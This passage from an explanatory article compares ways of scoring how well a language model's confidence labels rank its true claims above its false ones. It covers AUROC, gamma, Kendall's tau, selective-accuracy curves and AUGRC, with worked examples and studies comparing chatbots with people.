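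Dividing by 2*mk* can slightly weaken propriety because the number of mixed pairs is uncertain until someone checks the claims. Suppose a model ranks five claims, A to E, and by its own estimate there is a 55% chance that only A and C are true and a 45% chance that only B is. Ranking by probability puts A and C first, then B, then D and E. If only B is true, this ranking misorders 2 of the 4 mixed pairs. If A and C are true, putting B first misorders 2 of the 6 mixed pairs. Putting B first therefore gives a lower expected share of misordered pairs, about 18% compared with 23% for ranking by probability.

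| Ranking | Expected total penalty | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and C above B (by probability) | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| B above A and C | 2.2 | 0.82 |

The ranking by probability has the lower expected penalty, but the other ranking has the higher expected AUROC, because a mistake lowers AUROC more when there are fewer mixed pairs. This cannot happen if the model treats the claims as independent, because then which of two claims is the true one has no bearing on how many of the others are true. The problem should therefore rarely matter for a test set of unrelated questions.

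A list of test claims is also much smaller than the set Fitelson and McCarthy had in mind. Raidl and Spohn present the measure as a sum over all pairs of propositions that can be built from the possible worlds, including combinations such as "the first claim or the second" and "neither the third nor the fourth". Ten logically unrelated claims allow 1,024 possible worlds and 2^1024 propositions, a number with 309 digits. The identity would still hold for all these propositions, since the algebra works for any finite list with at least one true and one false member, but no model could report a ranking of them. An evaluator who scores a plain list of claims therefore uses Fitelson and McCarthy's penalty for each pair but not their full sum. Two models with the same score on the list could still differ in how well they rank the combinations.

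Both measures give every mixed pair the same weight. Raidl and Spohn doubt that this is right for logically related claims, and the same doubt applies to a test set that repeats a claim. If Model A's false claim about Sydney appeared in three wordings, all labeled "certain", both measures would count one factual error three times. The total penalty would rise from 15 to 33, and AUROC would fall from 0.69 to 0.54.

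### Other ways to count ties

Statisticians have several other measures of how well two orderings agree. The ones below all divide *C* − *W*, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered ones, and differ only in the divisor.

- **Goodman and Kruskal's gamma** is (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *W*). It leaves tied pairs out altogether.
- **Somers' D** is (*C* − *W*) / *mk*. It counts tied pairs in the denominator, and it always equals 2 × AUROC − 1.
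- **Kendall's tau-a** is (*C* − *W*) divided by the number of all pairs, including those with two true or two false claims. For *N* claims, that number is *N*(*N* − 1)/2.
- **Kendall's tau-b** is (*C* − *W*) / √(*mk* × *L*), where *L* is the number of pairs with different labels, whether or not the pairs are mixed.

For a given answer key, Somers' D and tau-a always score the same one of two rankings higher as AUROC does, because their denominators do not depend on the confidence labels. Gamma and tau-b may score the other one higher. For example, suppose Model B labels the same ten claims as Model A but calls nine "certain", six true and three false, and calls the remaining false one "unsure". Model B then orders six pairs correctly, misorders none and ties 18.

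| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered pairs | 13 | 6 |
| Misordered pairs | 4 | 0 |
| Tied pairs | 7 | 18 |
| Total penalty (lower is better) | 15 | 18 |
| AUROC | 0.6875 | 0.625 |
| Somers' D | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Tau-a | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gamma | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Tau-b | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Model A is better by the total penalty, AUROC, Somers' D and tau-a, and Model B is better by gamma and tau-b.

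Model B has a perfect gamma because it is right about every pair it distinguishes, but it distinguishes only a quarter of the mixed pairs. Model A distinguishes 17 of the 24, or 71%, and gets 13 of those right. Multiplying gamma by the share of mixed pairs that a model distinguishes gives Somers' D, which is 0.375 for Model A (0.53 × 0.71) and 0.25 for Model B (1 × 0.25). An evaluator who reports gamma can avoid misleading readers by also reporting the share of pairs distinguished.

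Tau-b is higher for Model B for a different reason. Model A gives the two claims different labels in 33 of the 45 pairs, while Model B does so in only 9, so Model B's denominator is much smaller. In effect, tau-b penalizes a model for distinguishing two true claims or two false ones. If a model gave all six true claims one label and all four false ones another, its tau-b would be 1. If it put the ten claims in a strict order, with every true claim above every false one, its tau-b would be only 0.73. Both rankings are perfect under the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty, which doesn't penalize distinctions between claims with the same truth value.

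Somers' D comes in two versions. The one that matches AUROC divides by *mk*. The other divides by *L*, which gives 0.27 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B and so reverses their order. Anyone using statistical software should check which variable it treats as the one to be explained. For the version that matches AUROC, this is the ranking, not the truth of the claims.

Model B's labels are more useful to someone who has time to check only one claim, because its one "unsure" claim is false, while only two of Model A's three are. But if that user then relied on Model B's other nine claims, three of them would be false, and the labels wouldn't show which. Which model scores better also depends on the penalty for a misordered pair. If it were three times the penalty for a tie, Model A's total would be 19 and Model B's would still be 18.

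### Why few labels can raise gamma

A model can raise its gamma by using fewer labels. If Model A merged "certain" and "likely" into one label, 3 correctly ordered pairs and 2 misordered ones would become ties. Its gamma would rise from 0.53 to 0.67 and its tau-b from 0.32 to 0.36, although its total penalty would rise from 15 to 16. Merging two labels raises gamma whenever the model orders the pairs between them less accurately than the other pairs it distinguishes. Model A ordered 60% of the pairs between "certain" and "likely" correctly, which is better than chance but worse than its overall 76%. If developers trained a model to maximize gamma, it could learn to omit distinctions that would help its users.

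The extreme case is a model that almost never hedges. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* test, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged 7.5% of the time. If every hedge had been on a wrong answer, gamma would have been a perfect 1, but AUROC would have been only 0.56, because most of the wrong answers would still have tied with the right ones. If the model had never hedged, AUROC would have been 0.5 and gamma would have been undefined, since its formula would divide by zero.

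Leaving ties out is still defensible. A tie may mean only that the speaker declined to compare two claims, and Raidl and Spohn deny that a tie is a mistake. Gamma measures how reliable a speaker's distinctions are. That is useful to know, but it does not show how much the labels help a user who has to decide about every claim.

### Gamma in research on human confidence

Psychologists used gamma to score human judgments long before anyone tested language models. In a typical experiment, participants study word pairs such as "ocean–tree" and rate how likely they are to remember the second word when later shown the first. The researcher then compares the ratings with what they remember. Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, reviewed eight measures for a related judgment, people's sense that they know something they can't currently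 recall, and concluded that gamma seemed best.

*New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) lists several of Nelson's reasons for favoring gamma. It assumes only that the ratings have an order, it can reach its maximum of 1 under most circumstances, and it works for tables with any number of rating levels. According to Vuorre and Metcalfe, Nelson also claimed that gamma was in theory independent of how well people did at the task. His review was very influential, and Higham and Higham say gamma is still by far the most common measure in the field.

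Gamma can reach 1, but this is a doubtful advantage because a score of 1 does not require much knowledge. In *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008) imagine someone who has learned 60 words, ten for each of six chances of recall (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). She knows and reports these chances exactly, then recalls the expected number of words from each group. Some pairs are still misordered, because she forgets two of the words she rated at 80% and remembers two of those she rated at 20%. Spellman and colleagues report her gamma as 0.84, but their figures give 760 correctly ordered pairs and 60 misordered ones, for a gamma of 0.85. Her AUROC is 0.89. Model B, which separated one claim from nine others, has a higher gamma than this person, who has perfect insight into her own memory.

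Another problem in memory research is that rating a word pair can change how well it is remembered, as Spellman and colleagues explain with the same pairs. People who rate a pair after a delay often try to recall its second word before doing so, and succeeding makes them more likely to recall it again in the final test. Someone who happens to recall the less well-learned of two words will wrongly rate it higher, but recalling it strengthens the memory, so the rating may come true. Labeling a language model's claim about a past event or a fixed fact does not change whether the claim is true, so this problem does not arise.

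The main criticism of gamma concerns response bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item. Masson and Rotello (2009) showed that gamma depends on this tendency as well as on how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Higham and Higham illustrate this with a participant who rates 50 word pairs on a scale from 0 to 100 and later remembers 30 of the words and forgets 20, which makes 600 mixed pairs. The table shows what happens when a researcher sorts the same ratings into different groups. Higham and Higham give the first three values of gamma, and the other figures follow from their data.

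| Grouping of the ratings | Correctly ordered | Misordered | Tied | Gamma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups | 554 | 28 | 18 | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| Five groups | 540 | 24 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| Two groups, split at 50 | 425 | 15 | 160 | 0.932 | 0.842 |
| Two groups, split at 60 | 378 | 18 | 204 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
| Two groups, split at 70 | 360 | 0 | 240 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

Merging ten groups into two at the midpoint discards information, yet gamma rises. The last two rows show the effect of bias. If two people have the same memory and the same private sense of confidence, but one says "sure" from 60 upwards and the other only from 70, their gammas are 0.909 and 1, while their AUROC is the same. AUROC can also change with the threshold, since a split at 50 gives 0.842.

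Masson and Rotello recommended measures from signal detection theory, which assumes that each answer has some underlying amount of evidence for it. These measures estimate the area under a smooth curve. They are free of response bias if the evidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, but Higham and Higham caution that little is known about whether it is. Some of the measures are also undefined if, for instance, a participant gives all of her right answers the same rating.

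Higham and Higham argue that much of the dispute is about estimation. Without ties, gamma would equal 2 × AUROC − 1, and the two measures would always agree. They therefore propose estimating gamma by calculating AUROC with straight lines, doubling it and subtracting 1. By the algebra above, the result equals Somers' D, though they don't present it that way.

They tested the proposal in 36 simulations, each with 100,000 virtual participants who rated 100 answers, half of them right. The simulations varied the number of rating levels (6, 10 or 101), how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, their response bias, and the spread of the evidence. The usual formula generally overestimated gamma, and the new method underestimated it, but the new method was closer to the true value in 31 of the 36. Most of the exceptions combined a bias towards high ratings with unequal spreads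 of evidence.

In these simulations, the "true value" is how well participants' underlying evidence would separate right answers from wrong ones if they could report it with unlimited precision. By that standard, AUROC is too low for someone who has to use a six-point scale. Given Kumaran and colleagues' finding about worded confidence, a low AUROC for three labels may likewise understate how well a language model could have ranked its claims. But it doesn't understate how much a reader can learn from the labels, because the reader sees the same ties.

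Rahnev (2024) says researchers have mostly assumed the properties of such measures instead of testing them, and assesses 17 measures, including gamma and AUROC.

### Scoring labels without converting them to numbers

Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky argued in 1993 for judging qualitative opinions by their order. Li, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *ConfTuner* (2025). They trained three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to state percentages that matched their accuracy, then asked them to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. They reported both calibration error and AUROC for the percentages, but only AUROC for the labels, because the three words don't correspond to exact probabilities.

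AUROC was slightly lower for the labels than for the percentages, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because labels are coarser. Replacing 101 possible percentages with three labels turns many ordered pairs into ties. In the identity, each correctly ordered pair that becomes a tie adds 1 to the total penalty, and each misordered pair that becomes a tie subtracts 1. AUROC therefore falls if more of the new ties come from correctly ordered pairs than from misordered ones. Gamma might have risen on the same answers, which would have made the labels look like an improvement.

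### Chatbots compared with people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, the largest comparison of people and chatbots described here, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments in which both groups answered the same questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They had planned to use gamma in the second and third experiments but switched to AUROC after comments from reviewers, and they describe AUROC as the less biased measure. The ratings were percentages, but AUROC uses only their order.

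The tasks were quite different from one another:

- **American football.** 502 people predicted the winners of National Football League games over ten weeks, about 50 people each week. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made predictions once a week.
- **Oscars.** 106 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners in nine categories the day before the 2024 ceremony. Each chatbot did so 15 times.
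- **Pictionary.** 164 people, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Each chatbot played 30 times.
- **Trivia.** 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 Major League season. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and each took the test 100 times.
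- **University life.** Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not public. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 each answered them 100 times.

Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC in two ways. In each cell below, the first figure is calculated from all of a group's answers pooled together, and the figure in brackets is the average of separate scores for each person or chatbot run.

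| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 (0.62) | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.62) | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.58 (0.63) | – | – |
| Pictionary | 0.79 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.83) | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 (0.55) | 0.57 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.62) | 0.65 (0.66) | 0.48 (0.57) |
| University life | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.54 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.57) | 0.52 (0.53) | 0.54 (0.53) |

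The two ways of scoring gave 28 comparisons between a chatbot and people. The chatbot did better in 10, people did better in 4, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. Scores depended more on the task than on whether the judge was a chatbot or a person. In Pictionary, both chatbots and people could tell good guesses from bad ones fairly well, but on the questions about university life, neither did much better than chance.

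People's pooled scores are lower than their average scores in every task. One likely reason is that pooling compares one person's ratings with another's. Suppose a cautious person gives 70% to a true answer and 60% to a false one, and a bolder person gives 90% to a true answer and 80% to a false one. Each has a perfect AUROC of 1. Pooling the four answers puts the cautious person's true answer below the bolder person's false one, so AUROC falls to 0.75. The average therefore measures more fairly how well an individual ranks answers, although Cash and colleagues treated it as secondary because each participant answered few questions.

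Gemini's Pictionary results show that a model can rank its answers fairly well and still be badly calibrated. On average, it guessed 0.93 sketches out of 20 correctly but estimated afterwards that it had got 14.4 right. Its pooled AUROC was still 0.74, close to the score for people, because it tended to give its correct guesses higher ratings than the rest. This AUROC is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.85, because there were so few correct guesses. Gemini made none in 11 of the 30 runs, so those runs had no mixed pairs and no AUROC.

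An earlier poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, also titled *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, reports some values of gamma. For the Oscars, gamma was 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for both people and Gemini. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 for football and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Pictionary. These values lead to much the same conclusions as the AUROCs, but one can't be converted exactly into the other because gamma leaves out ties and the samples differ. For the Oscars, for example, the poster reports 10 runs of each chatbot and the journal article reports 15.

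Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced every chatbot in the study, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models compare with people. Cash and colleagues collected their data over about a year and a half and saw no sign that newer generations ranked their answers better. But they changed the task each time they changed the models, so any improvement is hard to separate from changes in task difficulty. They also note that repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent the way answers from different people are. The variation across a hundred runs of Claude Haiku reflects how consistently one model behaves, rather than how much individuals differ.

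## Measures that weigh mistakes at the top more heavily

Someone who gets a ranked list of claims from a model will probably act on the first few and check the rest. A false claim at the top then does more harm than one in the middle, which the user may still catch. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because a false claim lowers it in proportion to the number of true claims ranked below it. Moving a false claim up past one true claim therefore lowers AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list.

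Consider two rankings of five claims, from top to bottom:

- false, true, true, true, false;
- true, false, true, false, true.

Each ranking misorders three of its six mixed pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. But someone who acts only on the top claim will be wrong with the first ranking and right with the second.

### The selective accuracy curve

Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the claims left after a user sets aside those the model is least confident in. Coverage is the share of claims kept. To plot selective accuracy against coverage, an evaluator starts with the top-ranked claim and adds the others one at a time in rank order, calculating the accuracy of the accepted claims at each step. The area under the curve is the average of these accuracies.

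| Claims accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, true, true, false | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.503 |
| true, false, true, false, true | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 0.653 |

*Operadic consistency* (2026) calculates the area this way for language models and reports it alongside AUROC. Many researchers plot the error rate instead, as Yonatan Geifman and colleagues did in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). The area under that curve, AURC, is 1 minus the area used here, so lower values are better.

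A false claim near the top counts more because it is among the accepted claims at almost every cut-off and makes up a large share of them at the early ones. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives the exact weight. In a list of *n* claims, a false claim in position *j* adds (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n* to AURC. With five claims, the weights from top to bottom are 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. In a list of 1,000, a false claim at the top adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle.

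With these weights, a model maximizes the expected area by ranking claims by its own probabilities. This result is derived here, not taken from published work. Swapping two neighboring claims changes the accuracy only at the cut-off between them, and the expected accuracy there is higher if the more probable claim comes first. The area is therefore proper in the same sense as the Fitelson–McCarthy penalty. Unlike AUROC, it stays proper even if the truth of one claim depends on the truth of another.

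Developers can also use rank-based weights to train a model. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, asked small models to state their confidence with each answer, then rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties for answers ranked as more confident. On questions like those used in training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, got 66.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 53.5% when the reward combined correctness with the Brier score and 45.5% when it used correctness alone. Its calibration error was 0.24, much worse than the 0.05 with the Brier score.

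A better area under the curve does not guarantee that a user can rely on many of a model's answers. When Luo and colleagues required 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, their model met the target only by setting aside 97% of the questions.

An error's position is also only a rough guide to the harm it does. A wrong drug dose halfway down a list may matter more than a wrong birth year at the top. *UtilityBench* proves that AURC cannot reflect such differences, because it depends only on which positions hold errors. The same is true of every other measure in this section.

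### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. For example, a third ranking of five claims runs true, false, false, true, true. It misorders four of the six mixed pairs, one more than the ranking with a false claim at each end, yet its selective accuracy area is larger (0.587 compared with 0.503).

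Traub and colleagues propose a different average. At each cut-off, the evaluator divides the number of accepted false claims by the number of all claims, not just the accepted ones. The average over all cut-offs is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, and lower values are better. If *p* is the model's accuracy, then

AUGRC = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − *p*)²/2

Traub and colleagues derive this with integrals, but for a finite list, counting pairs is enough. As before, the list has *m* true and *k* false claims, *n* in all. The evaluator plots the share of claims that are both accepted and false against coverage, joining the points with straight lines starting from zero.

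1. Each claim takes up a step of width 1/*n*. A false claim with *r* claims below it raises the curve by 1/*n* for those *r* steps, and by half as much on average during its own step. It therefore adds (*r* + 1/2) / *n*² to the area.
2. Adding up *r* for all the false claims counts every misordered pair once, and every pair of false claims once. The sum is *W* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2, where *W* is the number of misordered pairs.
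3. Including the *k* halves gives *W* + *k*²/2. If there are *T* tied pairs, each is misordered in half of the possible orders, so *W* becomes *W* + *T*/2.
4. *W* + *T*/2 is half the total penalty, so it equals *mk*(1 − AUROC). Dividing everything by *n*² gives the formula, since *m*/*n* is *p* and *k*/*n* is 1 − *p*.

Model A has an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.6875, so its AUGRC is 0.24 × 0.3125 + 0.08 = 0.155. Model B has the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.625, so its AUGRC is 0.24 × 0.375 + 0.08 = 0.17. A plain average over the ten cut-offs, without the straight lines, would be 0.02 higher for both.

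The formula also has a reading in terms of pairs. If someone draws two claims at random, AUGRC is half the chance that either both are false or a false one outranks a true one. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance itself, but their formula gives half of it.)

When accuracy is fixed, only AUROC can change AUGRC, so the two measures put models in the same order.

| Ranking, top to bottom | AUROC | Selective accuracy area | AUGRC |
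|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, true, true, false | 0.50 | 0.503 | 0.20 |
| true, false, true, false, true | 0.50 | 0.653 | 0.20 |
| true, false, false, true, true | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.24 |

In a long list, AUGRC penalizes a false claim at the top only about twice as much as one in the middle. The ratio is about the same for AUROC, because a false claim at the top outranks about twice as many true ones. Switching from AUROC to AUGRC therefore doesn't help an evaluator who wants mistakes at the top to count for more.

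The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If harm grows with the number of false claims a user acts on, AUGRC measures it directly. A user who will act on only a few claims cares about the error rate among those few, and for that user the third ranking is better than the first. Traub and colleagues accept the error rate as a measure at a single, fixed cut-off and object only to averaging it over all cut-offs. If the evaluator knows that users will act on the top tenth of claims, selective accuracy at 10% coverage is more informative than either area.

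Heavy weights at the top also make a score sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the other, but a worse AURC because of a few confident errors. Many of the photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. The same could easily happen with language models, since a model is likely to be rightly sure of a true claim that the key marks as false.

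In their larger test, which ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared only two methods and found that both measures led to the same conclusions. Both studies used images, so they are weak evidence of how often the choice of measure matters for language models.

### Claims with the same label

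Model A labels four claims "certain" without ranking them. Three are true and one is false, so selective accuracy at the first cut-off is either 100% or 0%, depending on which claim the evaluator puts first. The order of claims within each label can also change the total area under the curve.

| Order within each label | Area for Model A | Area for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims first | 0.811 | 0.887 |
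| Average over all orders | 0.707 | 0.660 |
| False claims first | 0.568 | 0.361 |

If a program happened to sort the true claims first, Model B would get 0.887, the score of a perfect ranking, even though it gave nine of its ten claims the same label.

One remedy is to break ties at random, as Shrivastava and colleagues did by adding a little random noise to each confidence score. The effect of chance largely averages out over many claims, but with ten claims, Model A could score anywhere from 0.568 to 0.811, and a second run could reverse the order of Models A and B.

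Averaging over all possible orders of the tied claims removes the effect of luck, and a formula in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, gives this average directly. Suppose *t* claims, *a* of them false, rank above a group of *g* tied claims, *b* of which are false. After accepting *j* claims from the group, the expected error rate is (*a* + *jb*/*g*) / (*t* + *j*). For the first of Model A's "likely" claims, this is (1 + 1/3) / 5, or about 27%, so the expected accuracy is 73%. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, also averages over ties, for predictions about missing facts in a database.

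The evaluator can instead report selective accuracy only where the label changes. Model A's accuracy is 75% at 40% coverage, 71% at 70% coverage and 60% at full coverage. Model B's is 67% at 90% coverage and 60% at full coverage. This is the only option that relies solely on the model's output. Random tie-breaking imposes an order the model did not produce, and averaging, though it favors no order, assumes that someone who accepts only some of the claims with a given label picks them at random. The label changes are also the only cut-offs a reader can apply using the labels alone.

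The disadvantage is that two models may have no useful cut-off in common. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because a model trained to decline some questions gives only one point on the curve. It adjusts the other system until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. Doing this with Models A and B again requires averaging within a label. At 90% coverage, Model A would have to include two of its three "unsure" claims, for an expected accuracy of 63%, compared with 67% for Model B. At 40% and 70% coverage, Model A is better, with 75% and 71% compared with an expected 67% for Model B. A single area under the curve doesn't show that the better model changes with coverage.

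Evaluators who still want an area commonly join the points with straight lines, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for thresholds on a confidence score. But Model A has no point below 40% coverage, so the evaluator must also decide how to draw the curve there. Extending it flat at 75% gives an area of 0.717, slightly above the average over all orders.

AUGRC avoids this difficulty. When a user accepts claims from one label in random order, the expected number of false ones rises in a straight line from zero, so joining the label points with straight lines gives exactly the average over all orders. For Model A, the strips under the three labels have areas of 0.02, 0.045 and 0.09, which add up to 0.155, as before.

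### Ranking quality and plain accuracy

One objection to both areas is that they mix the quality of the ranking with accuracy. They can score a model with useless labels above one with a perfect ranking. The earlier model that got nine of ten claims right but gave them all the same label has a selective accuracy area of 0.90, with ties averaged. A model that gets six right and ranks every true claim above every false one has an area of only 0.887. The first model also has the better AUGRC, at 0.05 compared with 0.08.

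Traub and colleagues treat this as a strength, because a system can protect its users either by making fewer errors or by flagging the ones it makes. They are surely right when the goal is to choose between models. The user of the first model will act on fewer false claims unless they set aside a large share of the list. How much accuracy counts relative to AUROC in AUGRC depends on the model's current accuracy and AUROC. For a model like A, one percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as two points of AUROC.

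The objection is stronger when testing whether a model can identify which of its claims are false. The cleanest solution is to keep the answers fixed and vary only the method of getting confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) did this for methods that estimate confidence from how much repeated answers agree. Every method scored the same answers, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison.

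When the answers differ, some researchers subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy from the model's AURC. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports this "excess" AURC for language models. But the excess still depends partly on accuracy. If a model gives ten claims the same label, its excess is 0.09 when nine are true and 0.29 when six are true, even though the labels don't rank the claims in either case.

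Subtracting the AUGRC of a perfect ranking from a ranking's AUGRC leaves *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC), and dividing that by *p*(1 − *p*) gives 1 − AUROC. Accuracy and AUROC together therefore contain all the information in AUGRC. The selective accuracy area adds information because it can differ between rankings with the same accuracy and AUROC, such as the first two rankings of five claims, only one of which has a true claim at the top.

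## Ranking claims by the words a model uses

Every measure described so far starts from a ranking, and a model that writes ordinary sentences does not supply one. The evaluator has to build it from the wording, in four steps:

1. Find the words in each answer that express confidence.
2. Decide which phrases rank above which.
3. Decide where to put answers that contain no such phrase, and questions the model declined to answer.
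4. Mark each claim true or false and score the ranking.

The second and third steps are judgments about language, but they can change the score a great deal.

### Finding the phrase

The quickest method is to search each answer for phrases from a fixed list, but a short list misses many hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for relying on as few as 16 or 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even". A word search can also mistake part of the claim for a hedge. In "students often use smartphones", the word "often" describes how common the habit is, not how sure the writer is. Similarly, "around 100,000" is a vague claim rather than a doubtful one. Tao and colleagues instructed their grading model to treat it as no answer when the right figure is 120,000, because it neither confirms nor contradicts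 that figure.

Many sentences contain more than one cue, as in "I think he was probably 20", and no simple rule combines them. Tao and colleagues therefore rate the confidence of the whole sentence, as do Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*.

Graders should ignore hedges when they mark claims. If a grader were more lenient towards "possibly Paris" than towards "Paris", hedged answers would look more accurate than they are, and a good ranking could get a poor score.

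### Why only the order of the phrases matters

Evaluators usually turn phrases into numbers because software for calculating AUROC requires them. Any numbers that preserve the order of the phrases, including ties, give the same AUROC, because it depends only on whether the true claim's number in each mixed pair is higher than, equal to or lower than the false claim's. Model A's AUROC is 0.6875 whether "certain", "likely" and "unsure" stand for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 or for 100, 2 and 1.

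An evaluator therefore has to justify only the order of the phrases, not any percentages.

The numbers assigned to the phrases can affect the ranking if an evaluator averages them over several runs. Suppose a model answers two questions twice. It calls its answer to the first question "almost certain" on one run and "unsure" on the other, and calls its answer to the second "likely" both times. If the three phrases stand for 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the first answer averages 0.55 and ranks below the second. If "likely" stands for 0.5 instead, the first answer ranks above the second, although the order of the phrases has not changed. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each run separately and averaging the AUROCs.

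### Fixing the order in the prompt or by asking people

The simplest way to settle the order is to state it in the prompt. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), a study of machine translation, gave models six labels: "very certain", "fairly certain", "moderately certain", "somewhat certain", "not certain" and "very uncertain". Readers might otherwise disagree about whether "fairly" or "moderately" is stronger, but the prompt specifies which one the model should use for higher confidence. This works only if the evaluator controls the prompt. It also tests how a model uses a scale it was given, which may differ from how it hedges in ordinary conversation.

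For free text, an evaluator can ask people how confident each sentence sounds. Tao and colleagues had four language models write 40,000 sentences at five levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 of these and paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate each one from 0 to 100. The next table gives the ratings for six of the sentences.

| Wording | Lowest and highest rating | Average |
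|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that …" | 85–95 | 90 |
| no hedge | 70–85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that …" | 60–80 | 70 |
| "I would say …" | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might …" | 45–65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm …" | 25–45 | 35 |

The averages give a clear order, but most neighboring ranges overlap, so an individual rater could easily reverse two adjacent phrases. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

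Their published ratings probably make people look more consistent than they are, because the researchers tried to remove careless work by keeping only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable workers gave to sentences of the same intended level. If everyone had rated like the reliable workers, and the ratings had followed a bell curve, about two thirds would have passed. Only 12,762 of 50,000 (26%) did, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the final set. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly wrong, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have come from careful people who understood a phrase differently.

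An evaluator can reduce these disputes by using fewer groups. In 2022, Sabrina Mielke and colleagues sorted replies into three: "don't know", uncertain and confident. Tao and colleagues consider this too coarse, and it creates many ties, but people are much more likely to agree on three groups than on thirty phrases.

### Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model rate the sentences instead. Yeh and colleagues used three small models as judges, each rating every sentence three times. The judges' ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.69 with the human ratings from Tao and colleagues. Ignoring ties, the judges and the people put about 85% of sentence pairs in the same order. The prompt gave the judges some human ratings as a guide, so the agreement is not fully independent.

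Judges can also differ from people in how they use the scale. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate their sentences and found a mean squared error of 183, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 points out of 100. A small model they trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points. This difference is large for anyone who needs percentages but less informative for a ranking, since a judge that rated every sentence 14 points too high would still order them correctly.

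A more serious risk is that the judge rates the claim instead of the wording. According to Tao and colleagues, Catarina Belem and colleagues showed in 2024 that the numbers language models assign to hedges are highly sensitive to the models' prior beliefs. Suppose a judge rates "Paris is probably the capital of France" higher than "Lyon is probably the capital of France". Both claims use "probably", so they should tie, but the judge has used its own knowledge to put the true one first. The judge's knowledge would then raise the tested model's AUROC.

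Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge, as both teams did, may not be enough. A safer method is to hide the claim from the judge. When Yeh and colleagues built a dictionary of hedges, they had a model insert each phrase into sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home" and "There is a correlation between X and Y". The judges then produced up to 180 ratings per phrase. An evaluator could rank the test answers by the order of phrases in such a dictionary, without showing the judge any of the answers. However, this method ignores each phrase's context, including any other hedge in the same sentence.

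### Ranking phrases by how often they are right

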